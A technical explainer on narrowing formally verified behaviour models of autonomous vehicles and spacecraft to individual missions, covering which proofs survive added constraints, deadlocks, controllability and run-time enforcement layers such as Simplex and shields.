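# Narrowing a verified behaviour model to one mission at run time, and whether on-board learning may change the constraints

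## What does it mean to narrow a verified model to one mission?

An autonomous system is a machine that receives a goal and decides how to reach it. Rovers, drones, driverless cars and some spacecraft work this way, within limits that engineers set in advance. To gain strong evidence that such a machine will behave safely, engineers can write a behaviour model, a formal description of the states the system can be in and the moves between them, and prove that everything the model allows meets a stated requirement. The same machine usually has to carry out many missions, each with its own rules. Narrowing applies one mission's rules as constraints on the verified model, so that the system keeps only some of the behaviours the model contains.

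The constraints may need to change after launch. A thruster might weaken, or the ground might be softer than mapped, and the people who wrote the constraints may be too far away to respond in time. A learning component on board could adjust the constraints itself, but then it is hard to know whether the original proof still holds.

Engineers narrow one general model mainly to avoid the work of verifying a new controller for every mission. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), which describes a method for collecting safety evidence about software that reconfigures itself, notes that writing verifiable models and verifying the controller both take effort. Revising a design can mean repeating that work. Yip and Lüttgen (2024), in *Heterogeneous Specification of Spacecraft Software*, report that spacecraft engineers typically revise their designs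 ad hoc, which may introduce new functions and errors, so the result counts as a new system and needs complete reanalysis.

Experience with ordinary flight software supports the same conclusion, although it concerns the work of writing and testing code, not proving it correct. Mikaelian, Manglapus and Tuszynski (2025), in *Evaluating Flight Software Effort Estimation and Reusability Approaches for Planetary Exploration*, consider it infeasible for each planetary mission to build its software infrastructure anew. They also warn that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), where they work, has habitually overestimated the savings from reuse. Modifying inherited code can be slower and more error-prone than writing new code, and a module that needs changes to 50–60% of its content is effectively new. If proofs are similarly hard to reuse after changes, there is a good case for leaving the general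 model unchanged and adding rules around it.

NASA's Perseverance rover uses this pattern, with tests in place of most of the proofs. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes how JPL engineers checked the On Board Planner, which schedules the rover's activities on Mars, against 154 requirements in 32 sets of tests. The planner entered primary operations in October 2023. For each plan, operators now send a file of desired activities with time windows, dependencies and resource limits, and the planner builds a schedule within those limits.

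One vehicle can also serve many missions by replacing its controller in flight. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021) describes a drone that does this when it receives a new mission. Software computes a new controller from the new specification and swaps it in. The new controller has to take over from whatever state the old one has reached, and in one scenario it cannot begin the new mission at once because picking up the next package would violate the requirements. Narrowing avoids the swap, but it can only offer behaviours that the general model already contains.

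### States, moves and proofs

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) introduces state-transition models with a traffic light. The light has two states, red and green, and one action, which switches it between them. Two such lights that switch independently form a combined model with four states (both red, only the first green, only the second green, both green) and eight moves, two out of each state.

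The two lights must never show green together. This is a safety property, which says that something bad never happens. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, it is written □(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂), where g₁ and g₂ stand for "the first light is green" and "the second light is green", and □ means "always". One might also require that the first light turns green again and again, written □◇g₁, where ◇ means "eventually". This is a liveness property, which says that something good eventually happens. A recording of a few seconds can prove that the lights violated the safety property, but no recording, however long, can prove that they violated the liveness property, because the first light might turn green again just after the recording ends.

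Model checking automatically searches every state that the model can reach. When the search finds a breach, it returns a counterexample, usually a sequence of moves that leads there. For the two lights, a counterexample starts with both red and switches the first, then the second, so that both are green. The liveness property also fails, because nothing in the model stops the second light from switching for ever while the first stays red.

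Real designs are much larger. *Model checking of spacecraft operational designs* (Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) compared several model checkers on satellite designs of up to 254 state machines. Even with only two modes per machine, the largest would allow 2²⁵⁴ combinations, roughly 3 × 10⁷⁶. Some tools handle whole sets of states at once in a compact symbolic form, but the growth in the number of states remains the method's main limitation. In return, engineers can check every possible path through the model. Testing and simulation, as Chrszon and colleagues point out, can show that errors exist but not that none remain, because in practice no test campaign follows every path.

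In theorem proving, a person or a program uses logical rules to derive the requirement from a description of the system. The result can cover infinitely many states, which matters for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed and distance. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) mentions the use of theorem proving for precise reasoning about low-level control. With any method, a proof about a model applies to the machine only as far as the model matches it, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues say explicitly that the guarantees relate to the model.

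A spacecraft can also carry the model. In *A Comprehensive Approach to On-Board Autonomy Verification and Validation*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues built a prototype in which planning, monitoring and fault diagnosis all use the same formal model on board. In such a design, a constraint added to the model can affect all three functions at once.

### The verified envelope and the mission profile

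Most proofs depend on things the system does not control. Farrell and colleagues describe a common pattern for specifications, in which the system assumes that some properties hold and in turn guarantees others. An environment assumption is a statement about the world or the hardware on which a proof depends. One of the examples in Wongpiromsarn and colleagues is a robot that moves among six regions. It must visit region C₅ infinitely often, and it must eventually go to region C₀ whenever it receives a signal to park. With s for the robot's position, the formula is:

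□◇¬park ⇒ (□◇(s ∈ C₅) ∧ □(park ⇒ ◇(s ∈ C₀)))

Everything before the first arrow is the assumption that the parking signal is absent infinitely often. If the signal gets stuck on permanently, this assumption is false, and the whole formula is true whatever the robot does, even if it never parks. The proof is still correct, but it no longer guarantees anything about the robot's behaviour.

The verified envelope is the set of behaviours, with the assumptions about the world, for which the design-time proof holds. If M is the model, A the assumptions and φ the requirement, the proof shows that every run of M in which A holds also satisfies φ. The mission profile is the part of the verified envelope that operators permit on one mission. They define it with constraints, which are rules that forbid certain states, moves or commands. This is an old idea in supervisory control, a branch of control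 theory. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) summarises supervisory control as restricting behaviour to satisfy modelled constraints.

Chrszon and colleagues narrow a model by deleting every state that breaks a constraint and keeping a move from s to s′ only if both states are valid. For the two traffic lights, forbidding the state in which both are green removes one state and four of the eight moves, and the smaller model satisfies the safety property that the full one violated. Tightening means adding or strengthening constraints so that fewer behaviours remain, and loosening means changing them so that more behaviours become possible.

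Deleting moves can create a deadlock, a state from which no permitted move remains. Yip and Lüttgen note that a new constraint can have this effect, as happens in their small model of a spacecraft and its payload. An on-board rule also cannot remove everything that operators would like to exclude. The system cannot forbid uncontrollable events, which are moves made by the environment or by a fault, such as a gust of wind or a failed sensor.

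Car engineers use a related concept, the operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions in which designers intend a system to operate. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition that includes geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic, and recommends extending the idea to other autonomous systems. A car's ODD might be motorways in dry daylight. An ODD specifies only the conditions, whereas the verified envelope also covers what the system does in them. The proof applies throughout the ODD only if every condition in the ODD satisfies the proof's environment assumptions.

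An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The proof would be one piece of that evidence, along with test results and the reasons for believing that the model matches the hardware. A change of constraint might therefore leave the proof valid but still undermine the assurance case, for instance if the argument relied on a person having reviewed every rule. Re-verification means repeating all or part of a proof after the model or its constraints have changed.

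### Three mission constraints

A no-go zone is perhaps the easiest constraint to picture. If x is the vehicle's position and Z the forbidden region, the rule is □(x ∉ Z). NASA's Langley Research Center developed Safeguard, a device that tracks a drone's distance from such boundaries and from altitude limits, and acts to prevent a breach. According to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, its developers kept the functions simple and formally verified that it detects possible violations. The formula does not account for stopping distance. A drone cannot stop instantly, so a rule that protects the boundary has to take effect some distance before it.

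Parjan and Gaines list peak-power limits and minimum and maximum levels of battery charge among the constraints covered by the tests of Perseverance's planner. Software can check a peak-power limit by adding up the demand of the activities running at that moment. A minimum charge is harder to check, because an activity that seems safe now may leave the charge too low hours later. The planner therefore keeps a timeline of predicted charge and looks for a slot where the limits hold. A minimum-charge rule also requires a model that represents charge, so it can't be written in a model whose only states are "on" and "off".

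A ban on running two instruments together needs no arithmetic. Chrszon and colleagues call it a forbid constraint, meaning a pair of modes that must not be active at the same time. If each instrument is either on or off, the ban removes one of the four combinations. Yip and Lüttgen give the usual reasons for such restrictions, including limited processor time, memory and power, and the direction the spacecraft has to point. Some bans are permanent, such as the one on unfolding solar panels inside the launcher, while others apply only to a single mission and can end when it does.

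All three are safety properties. During the mission, a trusted component called the enforcement layer checks proposed actions against the constraints and blocks, alters or replaces any that would break one. In some designs, it does this by handing over to a fallback controller, a simple verified controller kept in reserve.

### What a learning component might change

Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should. A monitor can detect this, but detection doesn't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier in future, stop altogether, or drive only in less hazardous conditions. A learning component might change its own policy, its estimate of the world, or the constraints that bind it, and these changes affect a proof in very different ways.

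A policy is the rule a controller uses to pick an action in each state. Learning can change that rule, so with practice a vehicle might brake earlier. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) presents this type of learning. Its AutoSafe design lets a controller keep learning by trial and error under hard safety constraints. The paper leaves environments where the constraints themselves change to future work.

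An estimate of the world is a belief about some quantity, here the braking power that remains. Suppose a constraint requires the gap ahead to exceed the stopping distance v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration the brakes can deliver. At 20 metres per second, the gap must exceed 25 metres if a is estimated at 8 m/s², and 40 metres if it is estimated at 5 m/s². The lower estimate therefore permits fewer commands, although the rule is unchanged. If the component later raised its estimate back to 8 by mistake, it would dangerously loosen the limits on commands. If engineers proved the rule safe for every deceleration from 5 to 8, and the estimate is accurate, the weaker brakes are still within the verified envelope. If the proof assumed 8, the fault has broken an environment assumption.

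The component might also change the constraint itself, for example by forbidding motorways or replacing the formula for the gap. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) describes a method whose active constraints depend on the context that the system detects and predicts, and can tighten when conditions call for faster adaptation. Its safety argument depends on stated assumptions, one of which is that the constraints, as constructed, correctly encode the intended safety specification.

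The central question is whether learning may change the constraints. Changes to the policy or the world estimate matter where they affect the constraints. The braking example shows how an estimate can do this. A policy affects them less directly, since an enforcement layer can block a forbidden command whichever policy produced it. But the policy also determines which situations the system meets, and so which data it collects, and a later change to the constraints may be based on that data.

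A new constraint can of course be wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for testing and verifying systems that learn, calls for formal analysis of every candidate constraint before it joins the assurance architecture. People disagree about how much of that work has to happen before deployment, and about what a learning component may do afterwards. They give four main answers:

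- No learning in service. Engineers freeze every learned component before deployment, and only people change the constraints.
- Tightening only. A learning component may add constraints or make existing ones stricter, while any loosening is a matter for people.
- Any change inside a fixed envelope. A learning component may tighten or loosen the constraints, provided that the mission profile never leaves the envelope that engineers verified before deployment.
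- Any change that passes re-verification on board. The system may adopt new constraints, even ones that reach beyond the original envelope, once its own software has repeated the relevant part of the verification; Leahy and colleagues use the term "self-reverifying" for a system that updates its own verification, for instance by running more simulations or tests.

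## Which proofs survive when constraints remove behaviour?

If engineers have proved that every run of a model meets a requirement, and narrowing only takes runs away, then the remaining runs still meet it. A run is a sequence of states that begins in the model's starting state and follows its moves. Let Traces(M) be the set of runs of the verified model M, each written as the list of facts that hold in its successive states, such as "payload on". A requirement φ about runs is also a set of such lists, namely the acceptable ones, and M satisfies φ exactly when Traces(M) ⊆ φ. For a narrowed model N, the argument takes one line:

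Traces(N) ⊆ Traces(M) ⊆ φ

Nobody has to reopen the proof of φ, or even know how it went.

Katoen (2019) states in *Safety and Liveness Properties*, a university lecture on model checking, that N satisfies every requirement of this type that M satisfies if and only if Traces(N) ⊆ Traces(M). If N had even one run that M lacks, N would break the requirement "every run is one of M's", which M meets. Engineers who want all their old proofs to carry over therefore need every run of N to be a run of M.

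Deleting states and moves leaves only paths that were already in the original model. The starting state must also satisfy the constraints. If a constraint arrives mid-mission, the system's state at that moment counts as the starting state.

Katoen's theorem assumes that the model has no terminal states, which are states with no outgoing move, so every run continues forever. Narrowing can break this assumption by introducing a deadlock, which makes some runs stop early. Safety properties still hold, because any violation appears within a finite initial part of a run. If no run of M starts with a violation, no shortened run does either. Katoen remarks that doing nothing easily satisfies a safety property. A liveness property can fail, because a run may stop before the required event happens.

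One way to restore the premise is to give each deadlock state a move back to itself, as *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) does for Petri nets, a kind of model often used for concurrent processes. A run that reaches a deadlock then stays in that state for ever. But M usually has no run that does this, so inclusion fails instead, and the liveness proof is still lost.

### The spacecraft and its payload

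Yip and Lüttgen use a small model from earlier work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), in which the deadlock requires two reasonable constraints. A spacecraft cycles through three modes, from Idle to Prepare to Operate and back to Idle, and its payload is either Off or On. This gives six joint states. Each state has two outgoing moves, one by the spacecraft and one by the payload, for a total of twelve.

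The first constraint, the Operate rule, forbids Operate while the payload is Off, which deletes the joint state (Operate, Off). The second, the Idle rule, requires the payload to be Off during Idle, which deletes (Idle, On). Four states remain, and the table shows both possible moves out of each.

| Joint state | Spacecraft's move leads to | Payload's move leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Idle, Off | Prepare, Off | Idle, On (Idle rule blocks it) |
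| Prepare, Off | Operate, Off (Operate rule blocks it) | Prepare, On |
| Prepare, On | Operate, On | Prepare, Off |
| Operate, On | Idle, On (Idle rule blocks it) | Operate, Off (Operate rule blocks it) |

Only four of the twelve moves remain. The spacecraft can start operating only after the ground sends "prepare", "payload on" and "operate" in that order, and it then accepts no further command. By contrast, each machine on its own could cycle for ever.

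The deadlock occurs only when both rules apply, because there are two ways out of (Operate, On) and each rule closes one of them. Under the Operate rule alone, the spacecraft can go from (Operate, On) to (Idle, On), and the payload can then switch off. Under the Idle rule alone, the payload can switch off first, and the spacecraft can then return to Idle. Either rule alone leaves five states, eight moves and no deadlock.

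The proved properties hold or fail as the theory predicts. In the six-state model, the spacecraft never enters Operate directly from Idle, and this safety property still holds in the four-state model. The spacecraft can also return to Idle from all six states, but this is no longer true once both rules apply.

Chrszon and colleagues avoid the deadlock with a shared command that switches the payload off and returns the spacecraft to Idle in the same step. The four states then form a closed cycle. But each of the original twelve moves changed only one machine, so the shared command is new behaviour that the old proofs do not cover. For example, a proof that the two machines never change mode in the same step would no longer hold. Fixing the deadlock within the verified model requires relaxing one of the rules instead.

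When Chrszon and colleagues built a larger satellite model, constraints that forbid behaviour also interacted with constraints that require it, causing deadlocks that the team had not seen in the diagrams. Some came from simple modelling mistakes. In other cases the design had too many constraints, and removing an unnecessary one fixed the problem.

A search for states with no moves at all can miss such faults. Suppose the spacecraft also carries a heater that switches on and off freely. The joint system then always has a move, although the spacecraft and payload are still stuck. Yip and Lüttgen call this a local deadlock.

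### Fairness and the route to safe mode

Liveness proofs can also fail when nothing is stuck. The requirement □◇g₁, that the first traffic light turns green again and again, failed only because the second could switch for ever. Engineers often exclude such runs by assuming fairness, which means that if a move is possible infinitely often, the system takes it infinitely often. The first light can switch in every state, so the proof succeeds under this assumption.

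If a mission rule keeps the first light red, two states remain, and the second light switches between them forever. In the full model this run was unfair, because the first light could always have switched but never did, so the proof did not cover it. In the narrowed model the first light cannot switch, so the run counts as fair even though that light never turns green. The rule has therefore added a run to the fair set while reducing the set of runs as a whole.

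Ordinary inclusion is too weak a test for proofs that rest on fairness. A simulation is a common way to establish inclusion. It matches each move of one model with a move of the other. Büchi automata are models that accept a run only if it visits certain states infinitely often. *Almost Fair Simulations* (2026) points out that standard simulation is unsuitable for them because it takes no account of those states. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) extends five simulation relations that preserve safety so that they also preserve liveness.

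"The spacecraft can always reach safe mode" means that at least one route to safe mode exists from every state. In computation tree logic, a notation for branching futures, the formula is AG EF safe, where AG means "at every point on all paths" and EF means "at some point on at least one path". Narrowing the model can remove the only route and make the formula false. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) includes the standard theorem that simulation preserves ACTL* formulas, which quantify only over all paths. The theorem does not cover AG EF safe, because EF requires only one path. By contrast, "after a fault, every run reaches safe mode" concerns all runs, so its proof carries over to the narrowed model if narrowing creates no deadlock and the proof does not depend on fairness.

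### Events that no constraint can forbid

In Yip and Lüttgen's models, every move is a command from the ground, so a constraint can block any move. A real payload might also switch itself off because of a fault. If this happens during Operate, the joint state becomes (Operate, Off), even if the Operate rule forbids it. Engineers can delete this move from the model, but it can still happen in orbit. The proof about the narrowed model then does not cover every run the spacecraft can have.

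A condition for avoiding this mistake comes from supervisory control, and Ramadge and Wonham set it out in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). In their theory, a supervisor can disable only the controllable events. A set K of permitted event sequences is controllable if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

Here L is the set of all sequences that the unsupervised system can produce, and Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. K̄ contains every sequence in K and all its beginnings, and K̄Σᵤ contains each of these followed by one uncontrollable event. The condition means that if the system has done only permitted things so far and an uncontrollable event can happen next, the resulting sequence must also be permitted.

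The spacecraft's two rules fail this test when trips are included. They permit the sequence "prepare, payload on, operate", but a trip can follow it, and the Operate rule forbids the resulting sequence.

Ramadge and Wonham prove that, for a non-empty behaviour K that contains every beginning of each of its sequences, a supervisor can enforce exactly K if and only if K is controllable. If K isn't controllable, it has a unique largest controllable part, and they give an algorithm to find it. For the spacecraft, that part excludes (Operate, On), since a trip from there breaks the rule. The supervisor would have to block the "operate" command, so the spacecraft would never do its job. It makes more sense here to change the rule, for instance by requiring the spacecraft to leave Operate after a trip.

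In some systems, a supervisor can also force certain events that pre-empt uncontrollable ones. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) extends the theory to include this. For example, a quick shutdown might pre-empt damage from overheating. Whether a real actuator is quick enough depends on timing, which a model that records only the order of events leaves out.

Ramadge and Wonham's theory also explains why two rules that are harmless separately can combine badly. They mark some states as completed tasks and call a supervisor nonblocking if the system can always go on to complete one. Suppose the completed task is a return to (Idle, Off). Each of the two rules is nonblocking by itself if there are no trips. After "prepare, payload on, operate", the Operate rule allows completion by "idle, payload off" and the Idle rule allows it by "payload off, idle", but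 no completion satisfies both rules. Ramadge and Wonham call such rules conflicting. Controllability is different, at least for rules that only prohibit things, because if each rule passes the test separately, the combination passes too. Engineers can therefore check uncontrollable events one rule at a time, but they have to check for blocking with all the rules in force.

The formula above can miss a violation when the same event can lead to more than one state. The same sequence of events might lead to two supervisor states, one that permits a fault event and one that blocks it. The sequence that includes the fault is then still permitted, so the formula is satisfied even though one state blocks an event that the supervisor cannot prevent. *Overview of Controllability Definitions in Supervisory Control Theory* (Keiren and Reniers, 2025) compares nine definitions. When an event can lead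 to more than one state in both the supervisor and the system, only two of the definitions, which are equivalent, guarantee the original condition. Both require checking each reachable state, which is also the safer practice for a mission rule.

### What happens to probabilities

Many requirements allow a small chance of failure. Engineers often model systems with such requirements as Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the controller chooses an action in each state and chance then determines the next state. Each strategy (or policy) σ has a probability of failure, P(σ), so the verified model has a highest and a lowest P(σ) over all its strategies.

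Constraints remove actions, which leaves a smaller set of strategies S′ inside the original set S. The highest and lowest values can then move only inwards:

max over S′ of P(σ) ≤ max over S of P(σ)

min over S′ of P(σ) ≥ min over S of P(σ)

If engineers proved that the system fails with probability at most 0.01 under every strategy, this remains true after any removal of actions. A proof that the best strategy succeeds with probability 0.99 may no longer hold, because the constraints may have removed that strategy. The same distinction applies when strategies only approach the extreme value and none attains it.

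*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a robot moves among four locations while a second robot may get in its way. The first robot must reach its goal in at most 5 moves on average. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east first takes 5. Dräger and colleagues find a set of permitted actions that includes both first moves and meets the limit whichever one the robot picks and whatever the other robot does. If a mission rule then bans going south first, the limit of 5 still holds, but the robot can no longer achieve the average of 3.5.

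For a proof to survive, the constraints must leave at least one action in every state, a requirement Dräger and colleagues build into their definition. The constraints must also remove only whole actions, not individual chance outcomes of an action. If a manoeuvre leads to a forbidden state once in a hundred attempts, deleting that state and scaling up the probabilities of the other outcomes would make the model describe a manoeuvre that doesn't exist. The constraint has to either forbid the whole manoeuvre or allow it with that risk.

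Using constraints to create a bound that the full model did not have is much harder. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) study shields, which are enforcement layers that replace an agent's unsafe actions. They show that one existing design, which blocks any action that raises the risk too much at that step, gives no overall bound, because an agent can take several actions that each pass the test but together exceed the limit.

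They also prove that no shield can keep overall risk within a limit and still permit every acceptable strategy. In their example, the system moves to one of two places with equal probability. In each place, the agent can act safely or take an action that leads to certain failure. The limit on the probability of failure is 0.5, so a strategy that takes the fatal action in only one place is acceptable, but one that takes it in both is not. During a run, the shield has information only about the place the agent has reached, so if it permits both acceptable strategies, it also permits the one that always fails. It therefore has to rule out one of the acceptable strategies in advance.

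Designers can still get a bound if they accept that loss or give the shield more information. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent chooses safety levels for the possible next states along with its action. Every strategy the shield allows then meets the overall bound, as long as the strategy depends only on the current state and safety level.

### Stating what narrowing may not remove

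Engineers can also decide in advance which moves must stay. Modal transition systems, which *Labelled transition systems as a Stone space* attributes to Larsen and Thomsen, divide moves into "may" moves, which are permitted, and "must" moves, which are also required. A refinement of a model is a more definite version of it. As *On the specification of modal systems* (2024) explains, refinement can delete optional moves or make them required. It cannot delete a "must" move, so a narrowing that counts as a refinement keeps every move that engineers marked as required.

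This is too strict for the spacecraft, because either exit from (Operate, On) is enough and neither is essential by itself. *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (2022) describes a version in which a must requirement can list several moves, at least one of which has to remain. If the two exits are grouped this way, the Operate rule and the Idle rule each pass alone, but the combination fails before anyone uploads it.

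A state can keep an exit and still lose its route to safe mode, because the exit might lead into a loop. Engineers can protect access to safe mode by choosing one complete route from every state and marking all its moves as must moves. No refinement can then make AG EF safe false. However, some harmless constraints will fail the refinement test because they remove a move from the chosen route, even though another route would have served. *Non-reducible Modal Transition Systems* (2023) also states that modal refinement is sound but not complete, which means that a bad narrowing never passes the test but a good one can fail.

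Required (must) moves also help distinguish a deadlock from a proper ending. A lander that has finished its work and shut down has no moves left, but nothing is wrong. *Refinement for Transition Systems with Responses* (2012) defines a deadlocked state as one with no permitted move but at least one required move.

Yip and Lüttgen propose a form of refinement for spacecraft that keeps every operating mode reachable. Engineers may delete a command if a sequence of other commands leads to the same mode. In their model of an attitude control system, they remove the direct command from sun acquisition to standby, because the spacecraft can still reach standby through its guided-attitude mode. The intermediate modes must not appear in any constraint, since a constraint could otherwise remove the detour later. The detour takes two commands instead of one, so a proof that the spacecraft reaches standby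 within a certain time would need to be rechecked.

*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) uses live groups for requirements that something happen again and again. Suppose a system must keep visiting c or d, and can reach them from a. The moves a→c and a→d form a live group, which means that if the system is at a infinitely often, it must take one of them infinitely often. If a→d disappears, the system can use a→c without computing a new strategy. If both disappear, the group no longer gives the system a way to get from a to c or d. Groups computed for separate requirements can also conflict when combined, which forces a recomputation, although Anand and colleagues found such conflicts rare in their benchmarks.

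### What to test after narrowing

Software can do much of the checking. Chrszon and colleagues report that one model checker needed 50 seconds on a workstation for their largest design when its state machines exchanged no messages. With queued messages, the best tool managed at most 37 machines within their limits on time and memory. The following tests cover the ways in which narrowing can invalidate a proof:

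- Check that the state in which the constraints take effect satisfies all of them, and that every remaining move was already in the verified model. A new combined command needs its own proof.
- With all the constraints in force together, look for states that have no permitted move and are not intended endings. Then check that each component can still leave each of its modes, which exposes local deadlocks.
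- Repeat every proof that something is possible, above all that safe mode is reachable from every remaining state.
- For each liveness proof, list the fairness assumptions and find the moves they refer to. If the constraints have removed one of those moves, even in some states only, repeat the proof.
- From every remaining state, follow each uncontrollable event that the full model allows there. If one leads to a deleted state, the constraint has to act earlier or change.
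- In a probabilistic model, check that the constraints removed whole actions and left at least one in every state. Recalculate any figure that describes the best available strategy. Limits that engineers proved for all strategies still hold.

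## How are mission constraints enforced while the system runs?

A set of constraints that passes all of these tests on the ground still needs an enforcement layer to stop a vehicle from attempting a forbidden move. Engineers have four main ways to build this layer.

| Mechanism | What it observes | When it acts | What engineers must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command checker | A proposed command or sequence, and the current state | Before the command or sequence runs | The rules, the model that predicts what commands do, and the checking software |
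| Switch to a fallback controller (Simplex) | The current state and the proposed command | While the fallback can still prevent a violation | The monitor, the switching logic and usually the fallback controller |
| Barrier-function filter | The current state and the proposed command | At every control step, with larger corrections near a limit | The barrier function, the model of motion and the software that computes the correction |
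| Shield | The current state of a finite model and, in some designs, the proposed action | Before or after the controller chooses | The model and the program that computes the shield |

None of these requires a proof about the main controller, which can be a neural network or a human pilot. Engineers therefore need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. In principle, a controller could keep learning in service while the enforcement layer stays unchanged. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

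### Checking commands before they run

Observation satellites have mostly run long sequences of timed, low-level commands that ground staff generate and test. Operators can typically upload a new sequence only four to eight times a day. A satellite that could edit its own sequence might delete a cloudy image and take another picture. But a bad sequence can trigger the satellite's fail-safe mode, and recovery then takes hours or days.

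The software that fits new commands into an existing schedule solves a hard optimisation problem, often with heuristics, so proving it correct would be very complex. *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a telecommand verifier that checks the software's output. The verifier contains a small state machine for each instrument and function, and runs the proposed command sequence through this model one cycle of the satellite's controller at a time.

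Some rules apply when a command arrives. For example, the radio modulator may switch on only if the amplifier is already on. Other rules apply throughout an activity, such as the rule that the modulator and the memory output must both stay on during a download. The checker rejects the whole sequence if any command in it breaks a rule or reaches equipment that cannot accept it in its current state.

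The checker can look ahead to the end of a sequence because, in the model, equipment changes state only after a command and each change takes a known number of cycles. A fault in orbit could make the real satellite behave differently from the model. The model also leaves out some details of commands, such as the memory address to read from, so a sequence with the wrong address could still pass.

The checker can be trusted only if its software matches the satellite's requirements. In Mussot and colleagues' case study, three pages of requirements became two pages in a special modelling language, and a manual review took one day. A translator turns this model into Lustre, a language for control software, which a certified compiler can then compile to C. The team had not proved the translator correct, so a person still has to review the Lustre code.

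A more recent proposal, Glass Box, checks individual actions by an AI system on a small satellite against six rules. *Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) defines these rules, which cover spare power, temperature, collision risk, battery charge, radiation and the AI's confidence. If an action satisfies all six, the system carries it out. If a breach is less severe, the system flags it and takes a safe default action. If a breach is severe, the system blocks the command. The paper also specifies seven requirements in temporal logic, such as no AI processing while the battery is below 20%, and reports using automated tools to check them against the rules.

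Each rule compares a few numbers, so the checking time grows in proportion to the number of rules, N:

t = N × t_rule + t_log

Here t_rule is the time to check one rule and t_log is the time to write a log entry. Going from six rules to twelve roughly doubles the first term. That term counts only the comparisons, so it doesn't depend on the size of the AI model. But the confidence rule also needs an estimate that takes 20 passes through the model, and each pass takes longer in a larger model.

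In the paper's worked example, the satellite is three minutes from entering the Earth's shadow. Its solar panels produce 4.20 watts, its basic load is 3.70 watts, and the AI requests an image analysis that would use another 0.52 watts. That would leave a margin of −0.02 watts, and the power rule requires at least 0.5 watts, so Glass Box flags the request. Barma and colleagues say that it then defers the analysis by six minutes, until the satellite is back in sunlight. But an eclipse in an orbit like this lasts about half an hour, so the satellite would still be in shadow.

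So far, Glass Box is a specification with a worked example in a simulated satellite design. It leaves measurements on hardware to later papers. The rules are fixed for one mission profile, and the analysis covers a single satellite.

### Why checking the next action is not enough

The battery in that example is at 31%, which satisfies the rule that it must stay above 20%. Unlike Perseverance's planner, the rule uses only the current charge, not a prediction of what will remain after the eclipse. A constraint can hold now and after the next action even when a later violation is already unavoidable.

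In the earlier braking example, a car with sound brakes needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Still travelling at that speed 24 metres from a wall, the car has not broken a rule against hitting the wall, and in the next tenth of a second it will move only about two metres. A layer that checked only that step would approve any command, even though a crash is certain.

Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that satisfies the constraints at that moment. A safe set is a smaller set inside it, which the system can stay in for ever under a suitable controller. For a car at distance d from the wall, with speed v towards it and maximum deceleration a, the largest safe set is given by:

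v² ≤ 2ad

If every permitted command leads to another state in the safe set, a safe command will exist at every later step. Otherwise, the system may reach a state with no safe command. This can also happen in a finite-state model, where a permitted command can lead to a deadlock caused by two constraints together.

A safe continuation has to end in a condition that the system can maintain. A car can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can coast along an orbit that keeps a safe distance from its neighbour. Engineers can verify a small set of such conditions in advance, and on-board software can then check whether the vehicle can still reach one of them.

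### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture puts this idea into practice with a main controller, a fallback controller, a monitor and a switch. In one common version, each control step works as follows:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state to which the command would lead.
3. From that predicted state, it simulates what would happen if the fallback controller took over.
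4. If the simulated path satisfies every constraint and ends in a condition that engineers have verified as safe, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

The monitor accepted the previous command only after finding a safe path from the state that command would produce. If the prediction was right, that path is available when the fallback takes over. For simpler systems, engineers can calculate a large safe set before deployment, so the monitor only has to check whether the predicted state is inside it. This calculation can become intractable for complex vehicles.

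The F-16 fighter jet has carried a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre if that path would come too close to the terrain. The aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up. In May 2016, according to Hobbs and colleagues, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

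The designers of Auto GCAS also had to prevent it from acting too early, because pilots might turn it off after false alarms. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and began a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left. Their requirements put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions.

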